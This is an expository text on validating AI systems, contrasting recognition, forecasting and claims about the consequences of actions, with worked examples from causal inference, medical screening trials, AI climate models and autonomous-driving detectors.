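# Validating AI systems that choose by predicting the consequences of actions

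## Three kinds of claim an AI system can make

Validation means checking that a system is accurate or useful enough in the real world for its intended use. Engineers distinguish it from verification, the narrower check that a system meets its specification. For example, a program that calculates drug doses passes verification if it applies the specified formula correctly to every input. Validation checks whether patients do well on those doses, so a program that correctly applies a bad formula will fail it.

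AI systems make three kinds of claim, and each kind needs different checks. A perception system turns sensor data into statements about what is present. Examples include a car's object detector and a program that reads chest scans. A situational-awareness system combines many observations into a picture of the current situation, such as a live map of the aircraft around an airport. (In AI safety, "situational awareness" often means a model's knowledge about itself, such as whether it is being tested or deployed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the term that way, but this section uses the older sense.) A decision system recommends or takes actions, such as prescribing a drug, changing lanes or running a command on a computer. The argument for an action depends on its expected results, but people can observe only the results of the action taken.

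Good performance on one kind of task does not show that a system will perform well on another. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that, in statistics generally, description, prediction, causal inference and decision have different targets, assumptions and validation criteria.

### One patient, three claims

A woman of seventy comes into hospital with a fever and a cough, and the hospital runs three programs on her data.

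One program reads a patient's chest scan and reports "this scan shows pneumonia". This is a claim of recognition. It is true or false when the program makes it, and what the doctors do next doesn't change that. A panel of radiologists can check it against the same scan, or a laboratory can check it by culturing a sample.

Another program outputs "this patient will deteriorate by tomorrow". This is a forecast, and the hospital can check it by waiting until tomorrow. It implicitly assumes that she will get the care such patients usually get. Suppose that 10% of patients like her deteriorate on drug A and 30% on drug B, and that the doctors, choosing more or less at random, give drug A to 80% of them. A perfect forecast is then 14% (0.8 × 10% plus 0.2 × 30%), which will match the hospital's records. If the supplier runs out of drug A and everyone gets drug B, the true rate rises to 30%. The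 forecast is then wrong by a factor of more than two, although the program hasn't changed, because the 14% depended on the hospital's prescribing habits as well as on the patients.

The remaining program outputs "this patient will do better on drug A than on drug B", which is a claim about consequences. It compares two futures, and the hospital will see at most one of them. The forecast of 14% doesn't help with the comparison, because many different pairs of drug effects would average out to the same figure.

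A program that forecasts well can therefore be useless or even harmful as an adviser. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) describes an algorithm that predicts which heart-failure patients will die within five years. A previous hospital stay may be one of its best predictors, but nobody would try to reduce deaths by keeping people out of hospital. The algorithm identifies patients who need a decision about their care, but not what that decision should be.

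Their own classification divides the field slightly differently, into description, prediction and "counterfactual prediction". It puts the diagnosis of eye disease from a retinal image under prediction, alongside forecasts of death. For their purpose this is reasonable, because both tasks map inputs to outputs that someone can later observe. For validation, it is useful to separate diagnosis from forecasting, because the disease is already present in the image, whereas the forecast outcome depends on treatment that has yet to happen.

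Hernán and colleagues also allow an exception for systems whose rules are known and can be encoded in an algorithm. For decisions in these systems, the distinction between prediction and causal inference stops mattering. A Go program, given the rules and the board, can compute the position any move would produce and play as many practice games as needed. They put self-driving cars in the same class because physical laws determine what a car does if, for example, nobody operates the brakes. This reasoning is right about the car but much less convincing about other drivers, because physical laws don't specify their goals and reactions.

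### The parts of a decision system

Most decision systems have four parts, whether explicit or implicit. The partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent acting under uncertainty, shows how they fit together. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The agent cannot see the environment's state directly. It receives a partial observation and updates its belief about the state. It then picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state that depends on the old state and the action. A reward function scores the results.

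The world model is the part of the system that predicts what follows from an action in a given situation. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write it as p(s′, o′, r | s, a): the probability of the next state s′, the next observation o′ and the reward r, given the present state s and the action a. They acknowledge that the field has no consensus on the term, which researchers also use for many other things, including video generators. The dependence on a is what matters for validation, because a model without it can only forecast. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation.

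| Part | In the hospital | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the situation | Pneumonia, moderately severe, weak kidneys | Whether the patient in fact had these conditions |
| World model | Her expected course on drug A and on drug B | Whether patients on each drug fared as the model predicted for that drug |
| Objective | Survival at 30 days, minus a penalty for side effects | Whether doctors and patients accept the way it ranks outcomes |
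| Policy | The rule that turns her features into a prescription | Whether it picks the drug that the other parts favour, and how patients fare when doctors follow it |

Unlike the other two, the objective is neither true nor false. A hospital with an excellent world model and a policy that makes perfect use of it can still do harm because somebody chose early discharge as a proxy for recovery.

Examining a system's parts separately also helps to identify which one caused a failure. The crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an airliner that they had mistaken for a hostile aircraft. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley argues from reports of the accident that the error lay in the crew's picture of the situation (*An Introduction to the Concept of Situation Awareness*, in the same volume as Pew). Their rule for hostile aircraft, to warn and then shoot if the warning had no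 effect, was a separate matter. An investigator who knew only the outcome could not have told whether the crew's picture of the situation or their rule was at fault.

Many policies have no separate world model that a tester could inspect. For example, a developer can train a network by trial and error to choose a drug directly from patient features. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is an intermediate case because it learned an implicit model that, as Zidan and colleagues describe it, predicts only the quantities that planning needs. Leaving out the world model removes the intermediate predictions that a tester could examine, but it doesn't remove the claim about consequences. If the objective is survival and a network recommends drug A over drug B for a patient, a doctor who relies on that recommendation is accepting that similar patients survive at least as often on drug A as on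 drug B.

A policy that copies experienced doctors is a partial exception. Its output can be read as a forecast of what a doctor would prescribe, which testers can check against real prescriptions. Once the hospital treats the output as advice, it becomes a claim about consequences.

### Where situation awareness turns into prediction of consequences

Endsley's theory of situation awareness is about human operators, but designers of automated systems have borrowed it widely. Her definition, which Pew also adopts, has three levels: an operator perceives the elements of the environment, comprehends their meaning, and projects their status into the near future. For example, a fighter pilot perceives three aircraft and their positions and speeds, comprehends what their formation and location indicate about their objectives, and expects them to attack in a particular way.

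Perception and comprehension are both recognition. Comprehension is harder to score because there is no image of an enemy's intention to check the answer against, but what the enemy intends is still a fact at the time. Projection, at least in its simple form, is a forecast. An air traffic controller who sees that two aircraft will come too close has projected what will happen if both hold their course.

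Projection becomes prediction of consequences when the prediction depends on which action is being considered. A controller who says "These two will come too close" is making a forecast. When she says "If I turn the northern one left, they will pass safely," she is making a claim about an action, and she needs one such claim for every instruction she might give. Endsley's definition does not distinguish projection from prediction of consequences, and in practice people move from one to the other without noticing, because the same screen and often the same software serve both purposes.

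In automated driving, the boundary is a design choice. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review that follows Endsley's levels, describes two ways to predict other road users. The software can predict their movements independently of the car's own plan and then plan around them, which makes the driving reactive and less aggressive. Or it can condition the predictions on the plan, which makes the car more aggressive. For example, at a motorway junction, a planner whose predictions include other drivers making room will take a gap it would otherwise pass up. The review reports growing efforts to let prediction and planning inform each other, so that the car is neither aggressive nor overly passive.

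Data fusion, the discipline of combining readings from many sensors, makes this distinction more explicitly, even though military practice groups tools for awareness, planning and prediction together. Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* describes the field's standard scheme, the JDL model. Its level 2, situation assessment, covers the relationships among the things present. Its level 3, impact assessment, covers the effects of actions that the participants plan or seem likely to take, including how one's own plans affect the enemy's behaviour. Level 3 sounds like Endsley's third level, projection, but a system can project in Endsley's sense without representing any action of its own.

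### Potential outcomes and Pearl's three levels

Statisticians write Y(a) for the potential outcome under action a, which is the outcome a case would have under that action, whether or not anyone takes it. For the woman with pneumonia, let Y be 1 if she recovers within a month and 0 if she does not. Then Y(A) is her result on drug A and Y(B) is her result on drug B. We observe only the result for the drug the doctor chooses.

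Taken literally, "this patient will do better on drug A" means that Y(A) is greater than Y(B) for her in particular. A program can usually support only the weaker claim that patients with her recorded features, x, recover more often on drug A than on drug B, which is written P(Y(A) = 1 | x) > P(Y(B) = 1 | x).

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes the levels as seeing, doing and imagining.

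- Association, P(Y | a, x): of the patients like her who took drug A, how many recovered?
- Intervention, P(Y | do(a), x): if we give drug A to patients like her, how many will recover?
- Individual counterfactual, P(Y(A) = 1 | she took drug B, Y = 0): she took drug B and did not recover; would she have recovered on drug A?

The symbol do(a) means that somebody sets the action from outside, as in a randomised trial. Recognition and forecasting need only association, but choosing a drug for the next patient requires predicting the outcome of an intervention, written P(Y(a) | x) in potential-outcomes notation.

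Association and intervention are easy to confuse when a model takes an action as one of its inputs. In the junction example, a model trained on recorded traffic may learn that the car behind slows down when a driver merges. The merge may cause that car to slow, or drivers may merge because they see it already slowing. The recorded association is the same either way, but the gap will open for a car that simply moves over only if merging causes the car behind to slow. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) states the general rule that knowledge at a lower level almost always leaves questions at a higher level unanswered. There is also a proof that records of past behaviour alone cannot determine what an action would do.

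Evidence that establishes the effect of an intervention may also be insufficient to establish an individual counterfactual. In an invented trial, 70% of patients recover on drug A and 60% on drug B. Perhaps 10% of all patients would recover only on drug A, and none only on drug B. Or perhaps 40% would recover only on drug A, and 30% only on drug B. Both cases would produce the same trial results. A patient who did not recover on drug B is one of the 40% who fail on it, so her chance of having recovered on drug A is 10 out of 40, or a quarter, in the first case and 40 out of 40, a certainty, in the second. The trial is enough to choose a drug for the next patient, but it can't determine how likely this patient was to recover on drug A.

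Each level therefore requires strictly stronger assumptions or data than the one below it (*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, 2025). Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, note that any conclusion about interventions needs assumptions beyond those for association. According to *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on the scheme, randomised trials can answer interventional questions, but counterfactual questions require a structural model (equations for how each variable arises from its causes) or at least some properties of such a model.

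The philosopher Tim Maudlin has objected that the upper two levels are not distinct, since the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) responds to this objection with a formal result. In its setting, observational data and a graph of which variables affect which are enough to compute the simpler counterfactuals that belong to the level of intervention, while counterfactuals in general typically require the full causal laws. This preserves a three-level hierarchy, though with a narrower middle level than Pearl's. The distinction is worth keeping for validation because answers at the two levels require different information.

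Researchers commonly use "counterfactual" for questions about intervention as well as questions about particular past cases. Hernán and colleagues apply "counterfactual prediction" to the death rate that would follow if a whole population received cancer screening, which is a question about intervention, and *Machine learning in the social and health sciences* (2021) adopts their definition. Researchers who work on world models write of "counterfactual rollouts" when a program compares actions it has not yet taken. From here on, an interventional prediction is a prediction of what happens, in situations of a given kind, if someone takes an action. An individual counterfactual is what would have happened in one particular past case under a different action.

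### Records, confounding and coverage

The easiest evidence to get about a decision system is usually logged data, which records situations, the actions people or machines took in them, and the outcomes that followed. A hospital's log, for example, records each patient's features, the drug she received and whether she recovered. Such a log raises two separate worries.

Confounding is distortion that occurs when something influences both the action and the outcome. If doctors keep drug B for the sickest patients, its patients will die more often even if it is the better drug. Hernán and colleagues use the example of smoking in pregnancy and infant death. Women who smoke differ from women who do not in diet, drinking and access to prenatal care, and each of these independently affects the baby's risk. An analyst has to adjust for such differences, but should not adjust for every available variable.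 Birthweight is associated with both smoking and infant death, but smoking lowers it. Among low-weight babies, those of smokers die less often than those of non-smokers, so an analysis that adjusts for birthweight can make smoking look protective. The analyst cannot tell from the data alone that birthweight is the wrong variable to adjust for, and has to know how smoking, birthweight and death are causally connected.

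Coverage is the extent to which the log contains the actions a new policy would take, in the situations where it would take them. Coverage can be inadequate even without confounding. Suppose the hospital assigned its two drugs by lottery but never gave drug B to patients with kidney failure. The log would support a fair comparison for all other patients. But if the new policy prescribes drug B to patients with kidney failure, the log contains no examples of these patients receiving it, and ten more years of records under the same rule would not add any.

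## How perception and situational-awareness systems are tested

Testers mark a perception system much as teachers mark an exam. Take the hospital program that looks for pneumonia in chest scans. The tester first draws cases from the setting where doctors will use the program, say 1,000 consecutive scans from the emergency department. A panel of radiologists, helped by laboratory results, then decides which of these patients had pneumonia. Their verdicts are the reference labels. The tester runs the program on the scans with the labels hidden, compares its answers with the labels and reports the counts. An invented result might look like this:

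| | Patient had pneumonia | Patient did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program reported pneumonia | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Program reported none | 20 | 870 | 890 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The program is right on 950 scans, so its accuracy is 95%. This figure overstates how well it detects pneumonia, because a program that never reported pneumonia would score 90%. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real cases the program finds, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, 80 out of 110, or 73%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears, 870 out of 900, or 97%.

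Precision depends heavily on how common the disease is, which is one reason the cases have to come from the intended setting. In a clinic where only 2% of patients have pneumonia, a program with the same recall and specificity would raise 16 correct alarms and about 33 false ones per 1,000 scans, so its precision would fall to 33%.

Many programs output a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a program is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the scans to which it gives a probability of 70% come from patients with pneumonia. A calibrated program can still fail to distinguish patients who have pneumonia from those who don't. If 100 of the 1,000 patients in this test set have pneumonia, a program that gave every patient a probability of 10% would be perfectly calibrated on the set but couldn't identify which patients were more likely to be ill.

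Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn probabilities into alarms. Researchers often put off the choice by reporting the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) use AUC to pool studies of breast-screening programs, but they warn against relying on it. AUC averages over thresholds that no screening service would use, and two programs with the same AUC can perform very differently at the threshold a service does use.

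### How many cases a test needs

For an accuracy p measured on n independent cases, the 95% interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 95% accuracy on 1,000 cases, the margin is about ±1.4 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many cases. The recall in the table has a much wider margin, about ±8 points, because it is measured on only the 100 patients who had pneumonia.

The formula fails when a program makes no mistakes, because it then gives an interval of zero width. The tester can instead find the highest miss rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record. If a program misses a fraction p of cases, the chance of no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 cases, that chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so a clean run puts the miss rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the limit is close to 3/n.

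Only cases that contain something to detect count towards the 3,000. If 6 in every 1,000 women who attend breast screening have cancer, a tester needs data from about 500,000 women to include 3,000 with cancer. The cases must also be independent. Two thousand video frames from one drive show the same few cars, so they provide much less evidence than 2,000 separate encounters would.

### Why one test set can mark many systems

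The program's report doesn't affect whether a patient has pneumonia, so testers can use the same 1,000 labels to score this program, next year's version, a competitor's product and a junior doctor. They can do this without changing any patient's treatment.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) classifies decision-support tasks by whether the decision influences the outcome. It lists five sources of bias in the labels. Error in measuring the outcome can affect either kind of task. The other four, including confounding and outcomes that go unrecorded for some people, can arise only when the decision influences the outcome. For instance, a court can observe re-arrest only among the defendants it released.

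When a test set is reused to compare many systems, the best score is partly luck. One study in the review by Ciurescu and colleagues compared several breast-screening programs; the best had an AUC of 0.956 and the middle one 0.922. The reviewers first used the best figure in their average, but switched to the middle one during peer review because choosing the winner pushes the average up. A buyer who picks the top-ranked product on one test set should expect it to do a little worse on the next.

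A system's answer can affect whether testers learn the truth, even when it doesn't affect the truth itself. A woman normally has a biopsy only after someone finds her scan suspicious, so there is no biopsy result for a cancer that every reader missed. Ciurescu and colleagues accepted only studies that followed women with clear scans for at least 12 months to see whether a cancer appeared.

### Testing a fused picture

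A live map of the aircraft around an airport contains many objects and changes all the time, so testers score it over a period. They need to know where the aircraft really were, which they can learn from recorders on board cooperating planes. Then they count aircraft missing from the map, false aircraft on it, and identity switches, in which the map swaps the labels of two planes that pass close together. A common summary, multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), is

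MOTA = 1 − (misses + false objects + identity switches) / true objects,

with every count summed over all updates of the map. Five aircraft over 100 updates make 500 true positions. With 20 misses, 10 false objects and 5 switches, MOTA is 1 − 35/500, or 93%.

The score is the same whether the 20 misses are scattered or one aircraft disappears for 20 updates in a row, but the long gap is far worse for a controller. Testers therefore also report continuity, meaning how long each track lasts before it breaks and how long the gaps are. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from public driving recordings. One tracker reported a non-existent object 20 to 25 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. Another system missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds.

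Tests need to measure delay separately. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second covers a kilometre in four seconds, so a map that runs four seconds late can identify every aircraft correctly but show them all in the wrong place.

Developers commonly train a network on about 80% of their data and check it on the rest. Raz, Blasch and Chang (2024), writing about networks that fuse sensor data, argue that this split cannot guarantee that a system is fit for its purpose. In an example they take from the engineer Barclay Brown, a network trained mostly on military vehicles, which are typically green, may classify a green school bus as military. If the data include no green school buses, the reserved 20% has none either, so the check will not reveal this error.

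### Changing the conditions on purpose

Testers look for such failures by varying the conditions. The easiest way is to degrade the inputs by blurring images, adding noise or switching off a sensor. The original labels remain valid, since blurring a lung scan doesn't change whether the patient has the disease. Testers also break the results down by subgroup, such as age or make of scanner, though each subgroup has fewer cases, which widens its confidence interval.

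New sites are a harder test, as studies of breast screening show. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 studies, with 1,214,885 examinations, in which an AI program read the scans alone. The average AUC was 0.890 (95% confidence interval 0.858 to 0.915). The 95% prediction interval for a single site, which matters more to a hospital about to install a program, ran from 0.731 to 0.960, and a program at the lower end would read scans poorly. Neither publication year nor case selection explained the spread. Part of it must come from differences between the programs, since the studies didn't all test the same one. But the AUC also differed between patient groups within one study, at 0.903 for Swedish patients and 0.858 for American ones. The reviewers conclude that each screening service has to validate a program locally before using it.

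### Forecasts, weather and climate

Testers of a passive forecast have to wait for the outcome before they have a label. Everything above then applies, because the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. For example, a forecast of Thursday's temperature in Lyon doesn't change that temperature. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on such tests, AI models trained on past weather have begun to rival physics-based models even at about a month ahead.

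These tests can also show when a model is out of date because the world has changed. Landsberg (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, checked two AI weather models against 2020–2025 and an AI climate model against 1996–2010, periods outside their training data. The predicted northern winters were too cold over land and resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier. Results for extreme heat are more contested. Several studies had found AI models weaker than physical ones on record-breaking events, but *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that AI systems producing a range of possible forecasts missed fewer heat records than a leading physical system did. It attributes at least some of the earlier deficit to the choice of comparison. Researchers can settle this dispute by checking the forecasts against the recorded temperatures.

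Nobody can settle in this way how the atmosphere would respond to seas 4°C warmer than today's. That is an interventional prediction about a climate that no one has observed. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, put both kinds of question to the same eight AI climate models. All eight had learned from 1979–2014 in a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Each then simulated 1979–2024 from the actual sea temperatures, so the last ten years were new to it. Most came closer to the reanalysis than a conventional physics-based model did, although some underestimated the warming. (The comparison favours the AI models, because developers had not tuned the physical model to the reanalysis.)

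The researchers then reran the models over the same decades with every sea 2°C or 4°C warmer. They acknowledge that these runs have "no definitive ground truth". The best available check is physical theory, according to which air over the sea should warm about as much as the water, and land should warm more. Two of the models, NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM, came fairly close to this. Two others warmed the land no more than the sea. Three warmed the air over the sea too little and made the land colder, which is implausible. One of these three, cBottle1.3, had been among the better models at reproducing where the world warmed during the training years, so its historical score did not reveal the problem.

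Models can easily learn such mistakes from the historical record, because it is a single history in which many things changed together. Henn and colleagues barred the models from using carbon dioxide as an input because its concentration rises so steadily that a model could infer the date from it and memorise when the big El Niños happened. Beucler and colleagues describe a related problem with clouds, which respond both to warmth and directly to greenhouse gases. Temperatures and greenhouse gases have risen together, so a model can predict their combined effect correctly while misjudging each separate effect. The error would show up under a geoengineering scheme that cooled the planet but left the carbon dioxide in the air.

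Researchers can generate labels with a physical simulator. The AI model ACE2-SOM was trained on simulated climates with present, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide, and then reproduced a simulation at triple the present level, which was not in its training data. Beucler and colleagues write that such tests establish fidelity "to the reference, not to Earth". They add that physics-based models can't be checked against an unobserved climate either, and still give different estimates of how strongly the planet would respond. Physics-based models are trusted partly because they use laws such as the conservation of energy, which also hold in a warmer climate, and a test score on past weather doesn't provide that kind of support.

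### Bad labels and hidden intentions

Experts sometimes can't agree on a label. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the scans of 46 women whose cancer was found between screening rounds after a clear result. They decided that the original readers had missed 8 of the cancers and that 19 had been impossible to see. The other 19 showed minimal signs that might have justified a recall. A tester could therefore defend any count of missed visible cancers from 8 to 27.

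Other labels are clear but measure the wrong thing. Guerdan and colleagues cite programs that predict the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical need. Someone who can't get to a doctor costs little, however ill she is, so a program could predict costs perfectly and still send help to the wrong people. More test data of the same kind won't reveal this, because the error is in the labels. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from earlier work in which you imagine that the program predicts its label without error and ask what would still worry you.

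Testing judgements of hidden intent is harder than testing against a proxy, because there may be no label at all. If an unidentified aircraft approaches a warship and turns away, the crew may never learn whether the pilot meant to attack. Military exercises supply labels, because the organisers assign each pilot an intent, but a pilot in an exercise may not hide it as an enemy would. Deception makes the test cases unrepresentative, though their labels remain correct. Once an opponent knows that a detector recognises tanks by their outline, he can build decoys with that outline and cover his real tanks. The targets in the field then no longer resemble the test set, because the opponent has adapted to the detector's use.

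It is hard to collect as many examples of rare events as the rule of three requires. If a certain kind of debris turns up on the road once in 100,000 kilometres, a fleet has to drive about 300 million kilometres to encounter it 3,000 times. Testers usually stage or simulate such events instead, and then have to argue that these versions are realistic.

### Errors that matter to the decision

A detector can also score well even if its few mistakes are dangerous ones. The usual score for object detectors in cars is mean average precision (mAP). The tester varies the alarm threshold, averages precision over all levels of recall for each class of object, and then averages across the classes. Kaul and colleagues point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

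To address this, they convert each error into the driving effort it would cause. For a false object, they add up the speed the car would lose by braking for it. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking the car would need to avoid it. The false object that lasted 19 seconds would make the car lose 7.2 metres per second, or about 26 km/h. Avoiding the vehicle missed for 16 seconds would require a peak deceleration of 2.4 m/s², well short of an emergency stop. Between 65% and 93% of the errors they examined fell below their chosen thresholds for a critical error.

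Such measures are worth considering only if they track accidents better than the standard scores do. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulated driving. The correlation between a detector's score and the car's collision rate was 0.699 for mAP and 0.806 for the nuScenes Detection Score, which also counts errors in position, size and speed. It was 0.925 for the paper's own score, which also requires the predicted box to cover the whole object as seen from the car and to place it no farther away than it is. This is encouraging, but the score's inventors ran the test and the collisions were simulated.

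Planner-centred metrics also use the planner, the software that decides how to drive. The tester runs it twice, once on the objects the detector reported and once on the objects actually present, and measures how far the two plans differ. A missed car that does not change the plan does not count against the detector. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a lighter version, which scores the detector only on visible objects that significantly affect motion planning.

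When a detector's score depends on a planner, every detector must be scored again if the planner changes, because one that suits a cautious planner may do badly with a bold one. The difference between two plans also does not show whether either would have ended in a crash. Kaul and colleagues say that their measures, which need no planner, are for finding and ranking failures and cannot replace tests in which the car's choices change what happens next.

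### Accuracy and benefit in breast screening

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers on the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their breast scans read with or without AI support. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, which is standard practice. In the other group, an AI program assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups.

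Detecting a woman's cancer earlier helps her only if the earlier treatment does. The trial's main measure, the rate of interval cancers, came closer to measuring that benefit. These cancers surface between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, and tend to be more dangerous. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set out to show that AI was at most 20% worse and narrowly succeeded, but they did not show that it was better. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presented the result as a 12% reduction, but the data are also compatible with an 18% increase. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an absolute difference of 0.21 per 1,000, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.70.

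Sensitivity in such a trial is the number of cancers caught at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening caught about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. (An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, gave 6.1 and 5.1.) AI-supported reading therefore found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Some of the remaining 1.2 were probably cancers that the next screening round would have found. Others may never have harmed anyone, and detecting cancers of this kind is called overdiagnosis. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* collects estimates of its extent that range from about 10% to more than 50%. An overdiagnosed cancer counts as a correct detection and raises sensitivity, although the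 woman goes through treatment she did not need.

There is some evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation. The gain in sensitivity was in invasive cancers, not in-situ ones, the early growths that doctors most often suspect of being harmless. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38 compared with 48, although Gommers and colleagues present that comparison as descriptive only. The saving in labour is clearer, since radiologists made 44% fewer readings. But the trial covered one country and one AI system, and it has no survival results yet. Even survival results would give only an average for each group. Doctors treat nearly every breast cancer they find, so they don't see how the extra ones would have developed untreated.

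## Why actions not taken leave nothing to compare with

Doctors who treat a cancer never learn how it would have developed untreated, and anyone who acts is likewise unable to observe what would have happened otherwise. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. He defines the effect of a treatment on a patient as the difference between two potential outcomes, her result with the treatment minus her result without it. Her doctors can either treat her or not, so one result is always missing and nobody can observe the difference.

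*Problem of causal inference* treats the outcomes of actions not taken as missing data. In its example, a patient, Joyce, lives for four more years on the standard treatment. She would have died after one year if surgeons had given her a new operation, but no one will ever observe this. At least half of the information about the effect on her is missing. With ten drugs to choose from, nine tenths would be missing.

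A tester can't reuse treatment records as freely as labelled chest scans, because the records show only what happened under the treatments that doctors chose. When a new program recommends a different treatment for a patient, her recorded outcome can't show whether the recommendation was right.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. The first is to assume that, without the action, a case would have behaved as it did at some other time. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on is confident that it would otherwise have stayed off, but not if the light has been going on and off by itself all evening. The second is to estimate an average effect instead of an individual one, by comparing patients who got the treatment with patients who didn't. Both depend on assumptions that the observations usually can't test. For the average, the main assumption is that the two groups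 of patients are comparable.

### Two models that fit the same records

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same disease. Its doctors treated 500 of them, and 60% of those patients survived. They left the other 500 untreated, and 80% of those survived. Two developers each build a world model from these records.

In Model 1, the treated and untreated patients were alike, so the treatment itself lowers survival. In Model 2, the doctors treated only the severe cases. Treatment in this model raises survival from 40% to 60% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones.

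| | Model 1: groups alike | Model 2: severe cases treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the 500 treated patients | 60% | 60% |
| Survival of the 500 untreated patients | 80% | 80% |
| Survival if doctors treat everyone | 60% | 75% |
| Survival if doctors treat no one | 80% | 60% |
| Better rule | Treat no one | Treat everyone |

Under Model 2, half the patients have severe cases and half have mild ones. If everyone is treated, 60% of severe cases and 90% of mild cases survive, so overall survival is 75%. If no one is treated, those rates are 40% and 80%, so overall survival is 60%.

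Both models match the records exactly, but they recommend opposite actions. If the hospital treats everyone and Model 1 is true, 200 more patients in every 1,000 die than under the better rule. If it treats no one and Model 2 is true, 150 more die. Holding back some of the records as a test set doesn't help, since both models predict those equally well. Another million records from doctors with the same habits wouldn't help either, since they would only make the estimates of 60% and 80% more precise.

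A randomised trial can easily distinguish the models. Assigning treatment by lottery gives both groups about the same mix of severe and mild cases. Model 1 then predicts 60% survival with treatment and 80% without, while Model 2 predicts 75% and 60%. With 500 patients in each group, the margin of error on each figure is about 4 percentage points, much smaller than the differences between the two models' predictions.

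Records can also make a harmful drug look good. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a case in which some people have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps them and harms everyone else. Doctors can't see the resistance, but they usually prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant people have in this example. In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Yet 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% if no one did. About 44% of the doctors' patients survive, more than under either rule, because the doctors mostly give the drug to the people it helps.

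### Recording the confounder may reveal a gap

Severity is the confounder in Model 2, but recording it does not solve the problem if doctors treated every severe patient and no mild one. The log then lacks coverage because it contains no untreated severe patients and no treated mild ones, so nobody can estimate two of the four survival rates from it.

Recording severity helps if the doctors' choices vary among patients of the same severity. Say they treat 400 of the 500 severe patients and 100 of the 500 mild ones, and the survival rates are those of Model 2. Then 330 of the 500 treated patients survive (66%), as do 360 of the 500 untreated ones (72%). The treatment still looks harmful overall, but within each group it looks beneficial, by 20 points for severe cases and 10 for mild ones. Averaging over the groups gives the correct survival rates of 75% if everyone is treated and 60% if no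 one is. This works only if, among patients of the same severity, nothing else affects both the doctors' choice and survival.

Missing information causes confounding only if it influenced which actions were chosen. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) explains this for robots that push and grasp objects. A robot may lack information about a block's weight. If the policy that chose the recorded pushes lacked it too, the weight makes each outcome harder to predict but doesn't distort the comparison between pushes. The weight does distort the comparison if a human operator could feel it and pushed heavy blocks harder.

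### Accurate labels for the wrong question

A program can also score well on such records because the test measures the wrong thing. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a 1995 project in which the computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues trained programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, to help hospitals decide whom to admit. Their neural network did well, with an AUC of 0.86. But another program, trained on the same data, learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. This was true in the records because doctors often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept many of them alive. If a hospital had sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk, it would have taken away the care that made the prediction correct.

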